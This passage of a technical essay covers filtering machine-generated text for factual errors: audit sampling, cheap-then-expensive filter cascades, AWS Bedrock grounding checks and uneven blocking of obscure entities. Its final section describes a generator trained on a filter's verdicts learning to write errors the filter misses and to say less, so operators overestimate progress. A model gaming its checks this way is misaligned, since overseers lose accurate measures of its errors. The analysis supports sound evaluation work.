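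An operator can estimate the number of those errors by auditing a random sample. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the collection, so auditing 18 million statements takes no more labels than auditing one million. To measure the catch rate, the operator needs samples of both the statements the filter released and those it blocked.

The sample of released statements has to be larger than the sample of blocked ones because errors are rarer among released statements. In the opening example, a sample of 500 released statements would contain about six errors. From that, the operator could estimate only that there are between 70,000 and 400,000 errors among all released statements, which means the filter catches between 64 and 91 percent of errors. With a sample of 5,000 and about 58 errors, the catch rate narrows to between 76 and 84 percent.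 Both catch-rate ranges assume that the operator knows how many blocked statements are wrong, which can be estimated fairly well from a few hundred labels.

A large operation needs both random samples and samples chosen for their difficulty, like the 60 KELM pairs. The difficult samples uncover kinds of error that a random sample would probably miss, but they can't be used to estimate how common those errors are.

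### Cheap filters before expensive ones

Filtering large volumes of text also takes a lot of computing time. LettuceDetect was measured at 81 milliseconds per text, so checking 18 million texts would take 17 days on one graphics processor. A large LLM judge would need far more computing time. An operator can reduce the total by running a fast filter on every text and a slower one only on the texts that the first filter flags.

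The first filter, which takes less compute, should then err toward flagging too many statements, since the second can't catch errors that the first misses. If the first filter catches 95 percent of errors and flags 30 percent of correct statements, it sends 6 million of the 18 million statements to the second. If the second filter has the rates from the opening example and the two filters' mistakes are independent, the outcome is as follows.

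| | Statements the expensive filter checks | Errors released | Correct statements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive filter alone | 18.0 million | 180,000 | 1,710,000 |
| Cheap filter first | 6.0 million | 216,000 | 513,000 |

Using both filters eliminates two-thirds of the compute-intensive checks and 70 percent of the false alarms, but lets through 36,000 more errors. The reduction in false alarms depends on the filters making mistakes independently. If both flag the same loosely worded but faithful texts, the pair could block as many correct statements as the compute-intensive filter alone.

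The check that takes the least compute runs before generation. *I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), a successor to symbolic knowledge distillation, discarded prompts to which a language model assigned too low a probability, such as "Typically, a hall are planted at". This avoided generating ten statements for each bad prompt and then filtering them out.

### Grounding checks sold as cloud services

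Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers two filters through its Bedrock service for companies that don't want to build their own. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that takes a source, a user's question and a response. It gives separate scores for whether the source supports the response and whether the response is relevant to the question. The operator sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and chooses whether to block responses that fall below it or only report them.

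In one of AWS's examples, a bank charges 23.99 percent for late credit card payments, and a response gives that rate as the card's transaction charge. The check should mark the response as ungrounded, even though the number appears in the source.

The documentation lists summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions as supported uses, but not writing from tables or graphs. A response can have up to 5,000 characters and a source up to 100,000, which is enough for a few triples but not for a large table. The guide gives no catch rate or false alarm rate.

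The check has two versions. The default, Classic, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard allows reasoning and conversation, and scores different wordings of the same meaning more consistently. Classic's strictness may be an advantage for text that should express only what is in a record. AWS advises customers who switch versions to retest their thresholds, because the same response can get different scores. An update to the settings that doesn't specify a version resets the check to Classic, so customers can also switch by accident.

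The other filter compares responses with rules instead of a source text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the customer uploads a document, such as a benefits policy, and the service turns it into logical rules and variables. Language models then translate each response into the same variables, and a logical procedure tests whether the response follows from the rules or contradicts them. The service reports its findings but doesn't block anything, and it works only in English.

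The logic is exact, but the translation into variables can be wrong, and a verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check may return "valid" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. It could miss an added fact in a generated text for the same reason.

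AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure doesn't show what share of false statements the filter blocks, because a filter that passed everything would also recognise every correct response.

Google and Microsoft sell grounding checks too, and the public comparisons come from competitors. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* scores Microsoft's check at 0.65 and ranks Guardrails AI's own model first at 0.77. Guardrails AI also concludes that Google's check lags in accuracy. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tests the Amazon, Google and Microsoft checks alongside its own product on answers to pharmaceutical questions. Both companies may have tested fairly, but they have an interest in the outcome. Pharmaceutical answers are also a poor guide to text written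 from records. A customer would learn more by testing the checks on a few hundred of its own labelled texts.

### Uneven blocking

An overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose the correct statements in the opening example are split evenly between well-known and obscure entities, and the filter wrongly flags 4 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second. The overall rate is still 10 percent, but four-fifths of the 1.71 million wrongly blocked statements concern obscure entities.

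The evidence that filters behave this way is mostly indirect. A filter based on word probabilities may flag a rare surname even when the generator has copied it correctly, and an LLM judge that falls back on what it learned in training has less information about an obscure person. After Cherian and colleagues filtered a set of biographies, those of obscure people were still less accurate than the rest. Making them equally accurate would require deleting more of their statements, including more correct ones.

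Filters that compare text with data should be less sensitive to fame, but they can be sensitive to unfamiliar wording. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute many of XQDT's false alarms on KELM to training texts that follow the wording of the triples so closely that the verifier rejects looser phrasing. KELM's own filter was trained on WebNLG, which covers only a fraction of Wikidata's relations, so it may have given some texts low scores merely because their relations were missing from its training data.

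Even if a filter wrongly blocks correct texts at the same rate for every entity, it is more likely to remove obscure entities from the collection entirely. KELM has about three texts per entity on average, but an entity with only a few triples may have just one. If the filter wrongly blocks 10 percent of correct texts, independently of one another, an entity with one text has a 10 percent chance of disappearing, and an entity with three has a 0.1 percent chance. Similarly, the critic used by West and colleagues could reject everything GPT-3 wrote for an event, so they left GPT-3 with the critic out of a comparison that required an answer for every input.

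An audit can detect uneven blocking by comparing false alarm rates between groups, such as entities with few triples and entities with many. Replacing each blocked text with a templated sentence would keep the entity in the collection.

### Training on the filter's verdicts

An operator who has filtered millions of texts can use the verdicts to improve the generator. Bhagavatula and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL, which generated about 16 million general statements like "birds can fly". They trained a critic on about 12,000 statements labelled by people, then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the statements the critic accepted, and repeated the process. The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45 to 58 percent and then to 62 percent.

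The method can go wrong if the generator learns to write errors that the filter misses, or learns to include less information.

The first can happen without any search for loopholes. Suppose 10 percent of a generator's texts contain a changed fact and another 8 percent an added one. The filter catches 80 percent of the changed facts and 8 percent of the added ones (DeepSeek's rate in the check by Priyanka and colleagues), and it wrongly flags 3 percent of correct texts. After each round of training, the generator reproduces the mix of texts that passed.

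| | Texts flagged | Texts with a changed fact | Texts with an added fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 11.1% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| After one round | 5.1% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| After two rounds | 3.8% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

Training more than halves the errors, from 18 to 8.5 percent of texts. But the flags fall by two-thirds, so an operator who judges progress by the filter will overestimate it, and the filter misses nearly all the errors that remain. Reinforcement learning could make this worse because it directly rewards the generator for any wording the filter scores highly. Researchers have already used rewards to train data-to-text generators, as Efimov-Zhang and colleagues note. As a safeguard, Bhagavatula and colleagues' procedure trains the critic in each round on newly labelled statements from the current generator.

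There is better evidence that generators learn to say less. In experiments by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues and by Rebuffel and colleagues, filtering the training data led to shorter texts or more omissions. A filter that checks only for unsupported statements also directly favors shorter texts, because each extra statement is another chance for the filter to flag something true by mistake.

I2D2's published examples include "A board game can be fun" and "A board game may have fun components", which are hard to dispute but tell the reader very little. The critic may not be the cause, because the researchers also restricted the generator to short, simple sentences. West and colleagues found no loss of variety in their triples. The share with wording clearly different from the others rose from 68 percent without a filter to 80 percent with the strictest one, perhaps because GPT-3's bad triples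 tended to follow the same few patterns.

In data-to-text generation, the operator can counter the tendency towards short texts by also rewarding coverage of the source data, since filters detect omissions fairly reliably. Added facts are harder to deal with because the reward can't penalise the ones the filter misses. To measure them, the operator needs a human-labelled sample that is kept out of training.
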